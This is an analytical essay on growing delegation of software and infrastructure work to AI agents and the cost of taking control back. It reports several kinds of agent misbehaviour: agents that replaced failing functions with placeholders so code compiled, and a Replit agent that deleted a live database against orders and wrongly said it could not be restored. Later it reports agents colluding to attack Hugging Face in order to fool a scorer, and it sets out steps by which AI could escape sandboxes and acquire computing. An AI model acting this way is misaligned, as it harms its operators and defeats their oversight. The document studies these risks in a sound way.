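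Some projects have had almost no human authors from the start. OpenAI described a repository that began empty and reached about a million lines in five months, with three engineers directing AI agents. The agents opened and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before they are added to the shared code. An agent also wrote the first version of the repository's instruction file for agents. A speaker from GitHub said that the company's coding agent is by far the largest contributor to GitHub's own main repository. Copilot agents contribute 1.2 million pull requests a month across the projects GitHub hosts, according to its product announcement *Copilot*.

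Elsewhere people have rejected many of the changes agents propose. In May 2025, Microsoft began letting an agent propose changes to the core of .NET, software that many business programs need to run. Over ten months the agent opened 878 pull requests and the team merged 535 of them, according to a summary on daily.dev. The agent succeeded most often at cleaning up old code (85%) and least often at making code faster (55%). Its overall success rate rose from 42% to about 71% once the team gave it proper setup instructions. Reviewing code replaced writing it as the team's bottleneck.

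Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same bottleneck in data from 718 firms. They used records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, to compare firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of changes, so output rose less than productivity. So reviewers at these firms were still checking changes closely, which is part of the friction that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow adoption.

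### Rewriting whole programs

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and people download its command-line tool more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026 its creator, Sumner, used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in eleven days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he disclosed that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and that he used a model the company hadn't yet released.

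Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote it, two others looked for reasons it would fail, and another applied the corrections. At first, the copies interfered with one another by running commands that set aside or discarded unfinished changes. Later, when told to make the code compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. Sumner responded to such problems by changing the copies' instructions rather than repairing the code by hand.

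Sumner also read much of the new code alongside the old. But the change added more than a million lines, so he relied heavily on Bun's existing tests, which make over a million separate checks, and merged the new version only when it passed all the tests. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed a year to do it. The translation introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has fixed.

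Coding agents have already rewritten part of the software they run on. Since 17 June, Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for running these agents, has used a version of Bun that agents rewrote. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found signs of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code.

GitHub similarly used Copilot to rewrite in Rust the software that runs Copilot's sessions, tools and calls to AI models. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents. Toub drove most of the work, which produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that, by his estimate, the project took around $120,000 of AI use and three weeks of his own time, and would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

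GitHub promoted the migration of its Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of one engineer, Toub, and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers that true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the code and built the parts that connect it to other programs. They also merged it gradually, through 128 pull requests according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). But those requests averaged more than 6,000 lines each, and Jovanović notes that no human read all 800,000 lines.

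Agents are unusually well suited to rewriting existing programs, because the old program serves as a specification and anyone can compare its behaviour with the new version's. Engineer's Codex warns, however, that agents miss behaviour nobody wrote down. It is harder to tell whether a new product does what it should. A close translation also preserves human knowledge. Sumner expects anyone who understood the old Bun to understand the new one, because the two look so alike. The engineers on OpenAI's repository have no earlier human-written version to rely on.

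### How much freedom users give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest public study of how much people let agents do. It used data from late 2025 and early 2026 on Claude Code, where the company could follow whole sessions, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' own agents. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message.

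At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user turned approval off. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned it off completely in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but people can only interrupt mistakes they notice, and some mistakes take effect at once.

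The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth stayed smooth when Anthropic released new models, so users' growing trust or ambition probably explains some of it.

In the sample of tool calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible. People took some part in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, but in 67% on the most complex. These figures are uncertain because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic cannot see what happens in its customers' systems afterwards. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and the sample covers only Anthropic's models. No comparable public figures exist for agents that run on other companies' models.

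Anthropic has since made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, starting on 14 August 2026. In this mode, an automated check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. Large corporate customers had to opt in at first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justified the change partly by noting that users had approved 97% of permission requests and had begun a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off.

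Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and swapped one approval request in each session for a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and 5% after fifty or more requests. The gap between the testers and the automated check is very large, but developers may be more careful with their own work than the testers, who had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic also has a stake in the result, because it benefits when people leave its agents running.

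If this result holds in ordinary use, people who approve commands one at a time add little safety, and an operator could drop this kind of approval and have fewer failures. The game between the two data-centre operators was based on the opposite assumption, that dropping human approval leads to more failures. People seem much better at judging larger questions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole piece of work.

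But the automated check is another AI system from the same company, so the agent and the check may share a weakness. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built attacks to get past the check, and it missed 7% of them even after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

### Agents in live systems

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centers, and staff decided whether to apply them. By 2018 the system was setting the cooling itself at several sites. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors and chose the actions it predicted would save the most energy. Each site's ordinary controls checked its instructions against safety limits, and staff could take over at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%. When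 staff take over, cooling is less efficient but still works, so Google could stop using the system without much difficulty.

In scheduling, AI has written a rule that conventional software applies. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and tests programs. It had produced a short formula that Borg, Google's cluster scheduler, used to place jobs on machines. The formula recovered, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity, and engineers could read and debug it.

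AlphaEvolve also proposed simplifying a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and the designers verified the change before accepting it. An earlier DeepMind system arranged components on several generations of those chips. Outside researchers have disputed how much that system improved on ordinary design tools.

Cloud companies also sell agents that look after customers' services. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, for example, investigates faults, and customers can choose whether it needs approval before making a repair. No public figure shows how many customers let it make repairs without approval.

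In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at AWS, the company's cloud business. One outage lasted 13 hours. Engineers had reportedly let the tools, Kiro and Amazon Q Developer, make changes without oversight. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the tools had an operator's permissions and no second person had to review what they did.

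Amazon disputed this in what GeekWire called an unusually pointed rebuttal. It acknowledged one interruption, in December 2025, but blamed a person who had misconfigured the access controls. Amazon said the interruption affected only a service that customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It called the claim of a second outage "entirely false". Engadget later added Amazon's statement to its story, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026).

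The second outage remains in dispute. The two accounts of the first agree more than they seem to, since both involve access that was too broad. Amazon is right that any tool could have done damage with those permissions. But an agent, unlike an ordinary script, chooses its own steps, so a mistake in its permissions can have consequences that nobody considered. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems, which shows that a company can restore human approval, at least while it still has people able to give it.

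In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted the live database of a customer, the investor Jason Lemkin, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent also reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it.

Anthropic has described near misses of its own. In one long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand groups of running programs, and it queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. In another, an engineer asked it to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full administrative control. An automated check stopped both. There is no public count of the outages that AI tools have caused, or of those that people or other software prevented, so the failure rates of agents and engineers can't be compared.

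### What people still do

People do nearly all the physical work. Construction crews build data centres, electricians wire them, and technicians replace failed parts. Utilities run the power stations, mostly with conventional control software. AI helps with some of the paperwork. PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, announced in 2025 that it would use Google's AI tools to help process applications from new power plants.

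Chip factories are highly automated, but mostly with conventional software and robots that repeat fixed movements. People build the factories and install and maintain the machines. Even if AI systems ran every program, they would still depend on people for this work, at least until robots could do it.

Purchasing and ownership also remain with people and their companies. AI may draft a contract or forecast how many chips a company will need, but executives sign the order and boards approve the budget. AI systems can't legally own property in the main computing countries.

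This control is mostly formal, though, and doesn't guarantee that anyone examines the advice. A board that approves whatever its forecasting system recommends may resemble the engineer with four hundred changes to approve. No published data show how closely executives follow such recommendations.

### Who owns the new computing

The amount of computing is growing very quickly. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta all plan to spend much more on data centres and chips in 2026 than in 2025.

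The companies that make the leading AI models rent much of the computing they use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a broker's newsletter written before the filing became public, listed some of the reported deals, including more than $100 billion for AWS, $1.25 billion a month for capacity from Elon Musk's xAI, and a chip lease of about $36 billion. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had $34 billion of costs in 2025 and reportedly paid close to half of that to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing.

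Often one company shapes how AI agents behave and another can shut down the machines they run on. A cloud company could therefore cut off a developer whose agents were doing harm, but it also earns a great deal from that developer and may use the same agents to run its own services.

No AI company publishes the share of its computing that goes to agents working for the company itself. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, and that most of it went to research and development. But the cost of an experiment probably counts as research whether an agent or a person launches it.

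The share of computing that AI systems run is likely to grow. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and the company told investors that it could lose to rivals if it failed to do this. AI companies could probably calculate the share, since they already track which accounts use which machines, but only if agents have their own accounts instead of using engineers' accounts.

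## What it would cost to take control back

The more of a site's work agents do, the more its owner loses by switching them off. The hospital director in the earlier example has a working breaker but can't realistically use it. The right to switch a system off is unusable if its holder would lose more by using it than by putting up with the problem.

### What the exit cost consists of

Suppose one of the two data-centre operators dropped human approval years ago, and its board now wants people to run the site again. The most visible damage comes from the interruption. While the service is down or slow, the operator loses revenue, pays refunds and harms its customers. It also has to pay for a replacement, either other software, another supplier or more staff.

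Replacement can be expensive even if everyone cooperates. AI developers fit their models closely to particular chips and the software around them. *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), an analysis by the law firm BCLP, argues that moving to another cloud company therefore takes a lot of engineering work, which renegotiating a contract cannot remove.

Lost skill and lost understanding are easy to confuse. An experienced database engineer hired tomorrow would know how to run a database by hand, but she might still need months to work out why the agents arranged this one as they did. Finally, the operator loses customers to rivals while the site is offline, and some of them won't come back.

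These invented figures, in millions of dollars, show how the exit cost might grow:

| Part of the exit cost | While staff and old systems remain | After both have gone |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 15 | 150 |
| Replacement | 15 | 90 |
| Lost skill | 5 | 50 |
| Lost understanding | 5 | 60 |
| Rivals' gains | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 400 |

Interruption grows most because people who don't understand a system take longer to restart it.

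AI might also reduce some of these costs. Since agents can now rewrite very large programs cheaply, an operator could ask a rival company's agents to explain or rebuild what its current agents made. That would make switching suppliers cheaper, but it would help much less if the operator wanted to stop using agents altogether.

### When switching off is worth it

Suppose the board fears a disaster that would cost it *L*, thinks the probability is *p*, and could avoid it by paying the exit cost *C*. Staying costs *p* × *L* on average, so the board should revert to human operation only if *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

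If a disaster would lose $1 billion and exiting would cost $50 million, exiting is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is above 5%. Once the staff and fallback systems have gone and the exit cost has risen to $400 million, the threshold is 40%. A warning of a 10% chance of disaster would persuade the board to exit in the early years but not later. By then the board would be acting sensibly, given its position, in accepting an expected loss of $100 million rather than spending $400 million to exit.

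The rule assumes that the operator bears the whole loss. If the operator would instead go bankrupt after losing $250 million, leaving customers and the public to bear the rest, its threshold for leaving is 20% in the early years. Later, leaving costs more than $250 million, so the operator would stay even if disaster were certain. A government that counted everyone's losses would still want it to leave at a 40% chance of disaster.

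People also make mistakes. If human operation carries a 2% chance of the same disaster, taking control back removes only the difference in risk, and the thresholds become 7% and 42%. But a board that fears ruin more than an equal amount of ordinary losses would take control back sooner than the rule recommends. In practice, *p* is the hardest number to find, and the engineers who could have estimated it may no longer work there.

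The rule applies only while it is still possible to take control back. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts catastrophic cases by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. For the impossible cases, he recommends investing immediately in resilience that limits what an AI system could attack. The operator's case is the costly kind, and the cost depends heavily on what happens to the people who used to do the work.

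### How people lose the skill to take over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people struggle to take over from automated systems. Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they don't use, and they can't watch attentively for long when almost nothing happens. They also know less about the current state of a process they haven't been controlling. When the machine fails, something unusual has probably gone wrong, so operators need more skill than they did before automation, even though their skills have declined.

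Exit costs can rise as the original staff leave. Bainbridge observed that the first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand and still have those skills, but their successors never learned them. An organization could therefore automate a site, find that its staff can still take over, and wrongly conclude that this will stay true. Bainbridge also thought that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice.

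Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested how AI help affects learning in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a randomised trial from Anthropic. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete short tasks with Trio, a Python library new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz immediately afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which an engineer taking over from an agent would need to do. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was small enough to be chance.

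Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who left the coding to it mostly scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain things scored 65% or more. But people chose how to use it, so more curious programmers may simply have asked more questions and learned more. The trial also measured only how much people learned in about an hour, not whether experts forget what they know.

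*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to point out possible growths during bowel examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The true drop is plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

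This evidence is worrying, but weaker than it looks. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with AI, and the centres carried out far more examinations in the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even when they used AI in the second period, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than without it in the first period. That suggests the patients or working conditions had changed as well.

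Neither study followed people for years or included anyone who runs data centres. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use "enfeeblement" for the possible result that a whole society comes to depend on AI for thinking people used to do themselves. Bainbridge's mechanism makes that plausible for work people rarely practise, but nobody has measured how fast it would happen.

### When a government withdrew two models

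On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company disabled both models for everyone.

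According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm and concerned a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic considered the flaw minor and objected to recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people, but complied the same day.

In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The German broadcaster DW reported that the government then lifted the controls and that Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

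Anthropic's older models kept working, so customers had an immediate substitute, but it wasn't always good enough. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a programming project that its reviewer had to abandon because the older models made many more mistakes on it. He recommended software that redirects work to another model when one becomes unavailable, but asked what would happen if several leading models went offline together.

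The episode shows that a government could stop a leading AI model within hours. But the models were new, so few customers had had time to dismiss staff or rebuild their systems around the models. Customers also bore much of the burden of the officials' decision. A government that depended on the models for its own essential work would have found it harder to give the order, and another part of the same government was in roughly that position.

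### When the Pentagon replaced Claude

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything lawful, but Anthropic had refused to let the military use it for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He wrote "We don't need it" in the order, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase out the technology (Fortune, 2026). In early March the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk.

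Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that engineers could swap one model for another in minutes, but that rebuilding the software around it, getting security approval and retraining people would take much longer. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, also worried that staff would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. This is a small example of lost understanding, because users who had learned when to distrust Claude would have to learn when to distrust the new model.

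Staff and contractors told Air Force Times (2026) that they expected replacing Claude to be difficult. The head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff had gone back to searching data by hand in Excel. Others delayed the switch because they liked Claude or expected the two sides to settle. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, the intelligence and targeting platform it runs, because they included instructions and automated tasks that people had built with Claude Code.

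The move went faster than that contractor had estimated. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said about 90% of the classified work had moved, and that Maven had moved "months ago". It also reports Michael's view that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 5 October, according to a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

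That was about five weeks after the original target. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) puts the delay closer to two months and attributes it to the number of systems that contained Claude.

The courts were still deciding whether the wider blacklisting was legal. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a judge struck down much of it on 27 August but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. A month later, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Federal Times, 2026) reported that an appeals court had upheld the blacklisting from military contracts. Legal uncertainty may have encouraged some of the delay, since a later ruling could mean rebuilding a system twice.

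*Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief said the change hadn't hampered operations. He and Michael both had reasons to say so, and the complaints about Excel suggest that the change caused some difficulty. Still, a very large organisation removed a tool it valued from its most sensitive work in about seven months. This supports the sceptics, since people who expect to lose a tool they like may overestimate how hard it will be to give up.

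But the Pentagon kept using AI. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the blacklisting, and Google and xAI were available too. Kahn described the military's Claude as closer to a chatbot on top of existing software than to an agent running it. If agents had taken over management of the classified networks over ten years, replacing them would have been a different job. If every available supplier had insisted on the same restrictions, switching suppliers wouldn't have freed the Pentagon from them.

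### When ordinary software failed

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The update supplied 21 pieces of data to a program that expected 20, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the update had by then disabled about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows.

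Withdrawing the update didn't fix the machines. Many crashed each time they started, before engineers could reach them over the network, so staff had to visit them one at a time, start each in a restricted mode and delete a file. Some needed a recovery key to unlock an encrypted disk, and some companies kept those keys on servers that had also crashed. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of the affected machines were working again after six days.

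Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its loss at roughly $500 million. Most of its competitors recovered sooner. Delta's crew-assignment system had fallen so far behind that restarting it wasn't enough, because the airline no longer knew where all its pilots and attendants were. An interruption can therefore last much longer than the repair. The failure also shows that a fallback is dangerous if it depends on the system it is supposed to replace.

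Computers at thousands of organisations failed on the same morning because they all ran CrowdStrike's program. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that AI failures could become correlated in the same way if essential institutions depend on shared models. People recovered from CrowdStrike's mistake without much help from sophisticated systems, because the faulty file was easy to delete and enough people could reach the machines.

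Between November 11 and 17, 2026, Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency all had outages, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The timing was apparently a coincidence. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a link or a cyberattack. Microsoft said that AI hadn't caused its outage.

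AI may have contributed indirectly. Organisations were rushing to fix security flaws that AI had discovered, and hasty fixes can break things. The director of national intelligence blamed such work for the National Security Agency's outage. When the aviation network failed, controllers kept planes on the ground, which is a safe fallback but does not keep flights running. A society that could keep its computing safe only by shutting it down would find it very hard to take control back.

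None of the software in these cases was trying to stay in use. CrowdStrike's update didn't hide, and Claude didn't campaign against its removal from the Pentagon, though some of its users did. The cases are evidence of how long people take to replace or repair a service, but not of how much longer it would take if the system had its own aims and resisted.

### Whether delegation can stay reversible

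On an optimistic reading of these cases, people can delegate almost anything if they keep a fallback and test it. They could keep an older system running alongside the new one, hold contracts with two suppliers, and have staff do the work by hand for a day every few months. Google's engineers have disabled parts of their own systems in regular exercises since 2006. Kripa Krishnan, who ran the exercises, wrote in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012) that they could expose problems outside the software. For example, staff who needed fuel for backup generators didn't know who could approve the money.

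A fallback costs money every year and may never be needed. Suppose the data-centre operator could keep its exit cost at $50 million by spending $10 million a year for four years. Suppose also that there is a one-in-five chance that it then learns disaster is 30% likely. With the fallback, the board would leave for $50 million and avoid an expected loss of $300 million. Without it, the board would stay, because 30% is below the 40% threshold. The fallback saves $250 million in one case out of five, or $50 million on average, for a cost of $40 million.

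The fallback is only just worth having. If the operator would go bankrupt after losing $250 million, the fallback saves it only $5 million on average, and the operator would do better to cut it and let the public carry the risk. A legal duty to keep a fallback could change that.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, doubts that people could keep control of sufficiently capable AI systems. In his essay *Control Inversion* (2025), he argues that AI gives people power while it is a tool, but takes power from them as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous. He says people have meaningful control of a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that they could do none of this reliably with superintelligence, meaning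 AI far more capable than people.

Aguirre argues partly that control is a contest, which people would lose to an opponent that is faster and better at strategy. He also argues that a difference in speed would be a problem even without an opponent. He imagines a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the speed of her company, so that nearly 17 days pass there while she sleeps for eight hours. In *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025) describes how well-meaning staff find ways to work around her, since waiting for each decision would stop everything. Clark, who works at Anthropic, finds this quite persuasive. Aguirre adds that competition would push companies to delegate and to neglect control, much as in the game between the two operators.

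The example of the slow executive helps explain why a tested fallback might stop being enough. If her staff practised returning every decision to her, they would find that the company can't operate at her speed. Likewise, if agents had redesigned a network to run at their own speed, people who took back control might find that they could run only a fraction of it.

Speed alone doesn't prevent people from controlling a system, though. Computers trade shares far faster than any person can follow, yet American exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes if the main index falls 7% before mid-afternoon. The rule works because people chose it in advance and a short pause does little harm. Similarly, a slow executive could keep real authority over a fast company if the company could stop and wait for her without much harm. A fallback also only needs to keep essential services going. A hospital using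 paper charts is slower and makes more mistakes, but it can still treat patients.

Aguirre's argument therefore seems strongest where pausing is very disruptive, which depends partly on what people build. He also accepts that developers might in theory keep superintelligence under control by building it slowly from parts whose behaviour they can prove mathematically, though this would mean reversing most current priorities. He proposes in *Keep the Future Human* proving, for example, that a person can shut a program down. Such a proof wouldn't make the shutdown any less disruptive.

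His point about contests is harder for the optimists to answer. A drill is informative if the system behaves as it would in a real emergency. An agent acting to stay in use could let every drill go well while leaving the backups subtly damaged, or make the human staff look less capable than they are. Neither the Pentagon's experience nor CrowdStrike's provides evidence about that possibility. A shutdown drill also tests only the machines that the operator knows its agents are using.

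## How AI systems could acquire computing without permission

AI agents could conceivably break into or rent computers that the agents' operator doesn't know about. How likely this is depends on what the agents can do, what they try to do, and how soon people notice.

### The steps and what limits them

Agents seeking their own computing would first have to reach machines they were not assigned. Developers usually test agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers with little or no internet access. An agent would have to get out of its sandbox and then get into someone else's system, and security staff or monitoring software might notice it at either step.

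To grow further, agents could rent machines instead of breaking into more of them, but they would need money or someone else's account. Cloud companies ask for a means of payment, and for large numbers of AI chips they generally want a contract with a customer they know. A stolen account works only until its owner sees the bill. If an AI chip rents for $3 an hour, the agents would have to earn or steal about $1,150 a day for each copy of a model that needs sixteen chips.

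Running copies also requires the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Developers guard the weights of their best models, and the files are so large that moving them takes time and may show up in network traffic. Agents could instead run a model that anyone can download, but it would usually be less capable than they are.

Finally, the copies would have to survive once people started looking for them. Simple software can do this if owners neglect their machines. Conficker, a 2008 worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer), was still on roughly 400,000 computers in 2015. But Conficker needed almost no computing power, while a large AI model needs expensive chips, whose owners tend to notice when something else is using them.

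Agents inside an AI company could skip much of this, because the weights and the chips are already there.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them ExploitGym, a collection of hacking problems. In each problem, an agent receives a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters called the "flag". According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 problems included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Some of those 198 were impossible because the flaw didn't allow an attack.

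OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages on an internal system. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

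By 11 July, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. They eventually reached dozens of servers and obtained some private data. An agent had also broken into a customer's application at Modal, another cloud company. From 13 to 19 July, agents attacked OpenAI's own internal network and gained full administrator access to a cluster of research machines.

METR concluded that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it, rather than to get the answers. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any problem, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

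OpenAI learned late that its agents were involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and that OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, eleven days after the agents set up the board, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate. It stopped the tests, isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible, and admitted its part on 21 July. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, reports that OpenAI's agents used a public wiki as a message board in a separate incident.

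The agents completed the first step and part of the second, since they reached other companies' machines and used other people's accounts. But OpenAI mentions no copy of the model running anywhere else. The company had launched all the agents itself, so it could stop them by ending the tests.

Agents had been leaving messages on the same internal system since May. In an earlier cleanup, in early July, OpenAI's security team removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the agents' message board. Agents had a new one by 8 July. Nothing from the old board had survived, but OpenAI had restarted the tests without knowing what that board meant, and the same model, given the same impossible problems, behaved much as it had before. One OpenAI team had noticed messages between agents in late May, but the people handling the July problem didn't realise their significance.

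### Negligence or rogue agents

Some security researchers think "rogue AI" is the wrong description. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the sandbox was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the break-in negligence.

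OpenAI's own findings support much of this. The company already used software that checks agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running that software on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In later experiments, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when it ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT customers get.

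People set the original goal, but by the end many agents were taking instructions from each other, which makes it harder to say that they were only pursuing the goals people had set them. METR found that some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results might help the others. Many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of the task, then attacked it anyway. One hesitated over running unauthorised code until another agent posted "GO", which it took as permission. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

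Whether this counts as going rogue depends partly on how the term is defined. Negligence would be a more reassuring explanation if it were rare. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, which he runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also disclosed an incident in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine test. AISI later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack. Other organisations will probably make this kind of mistake if a specialist institute can.

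### Breaking into a well-defended network

Two OpenAI models have taken over a simulated company network despite its strong security. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that they succeeded in every completed run without human help. The network, Zero Energy, was AISI's hardest hacking test and had no deliberately planted way in. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Only that April, AISI had reported the first success by any model on a much easier network, which was small and weakly defended.

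*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test in which AI models tried to take control of a research department's Windows machines. The models started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login details for it. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429.

Several conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse to hack. The machines ran automatic protection, but no person or AI system was watching for attacks or responding to them. One of Windows' defences was off because it didn't work well inside the simulation. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers.

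That mistake makes it unclear whether the models could have got in from outside. The missing safeguards matter less here than they would for ordinary customers, because developers often test models without them, as OpenAI was doing in July.

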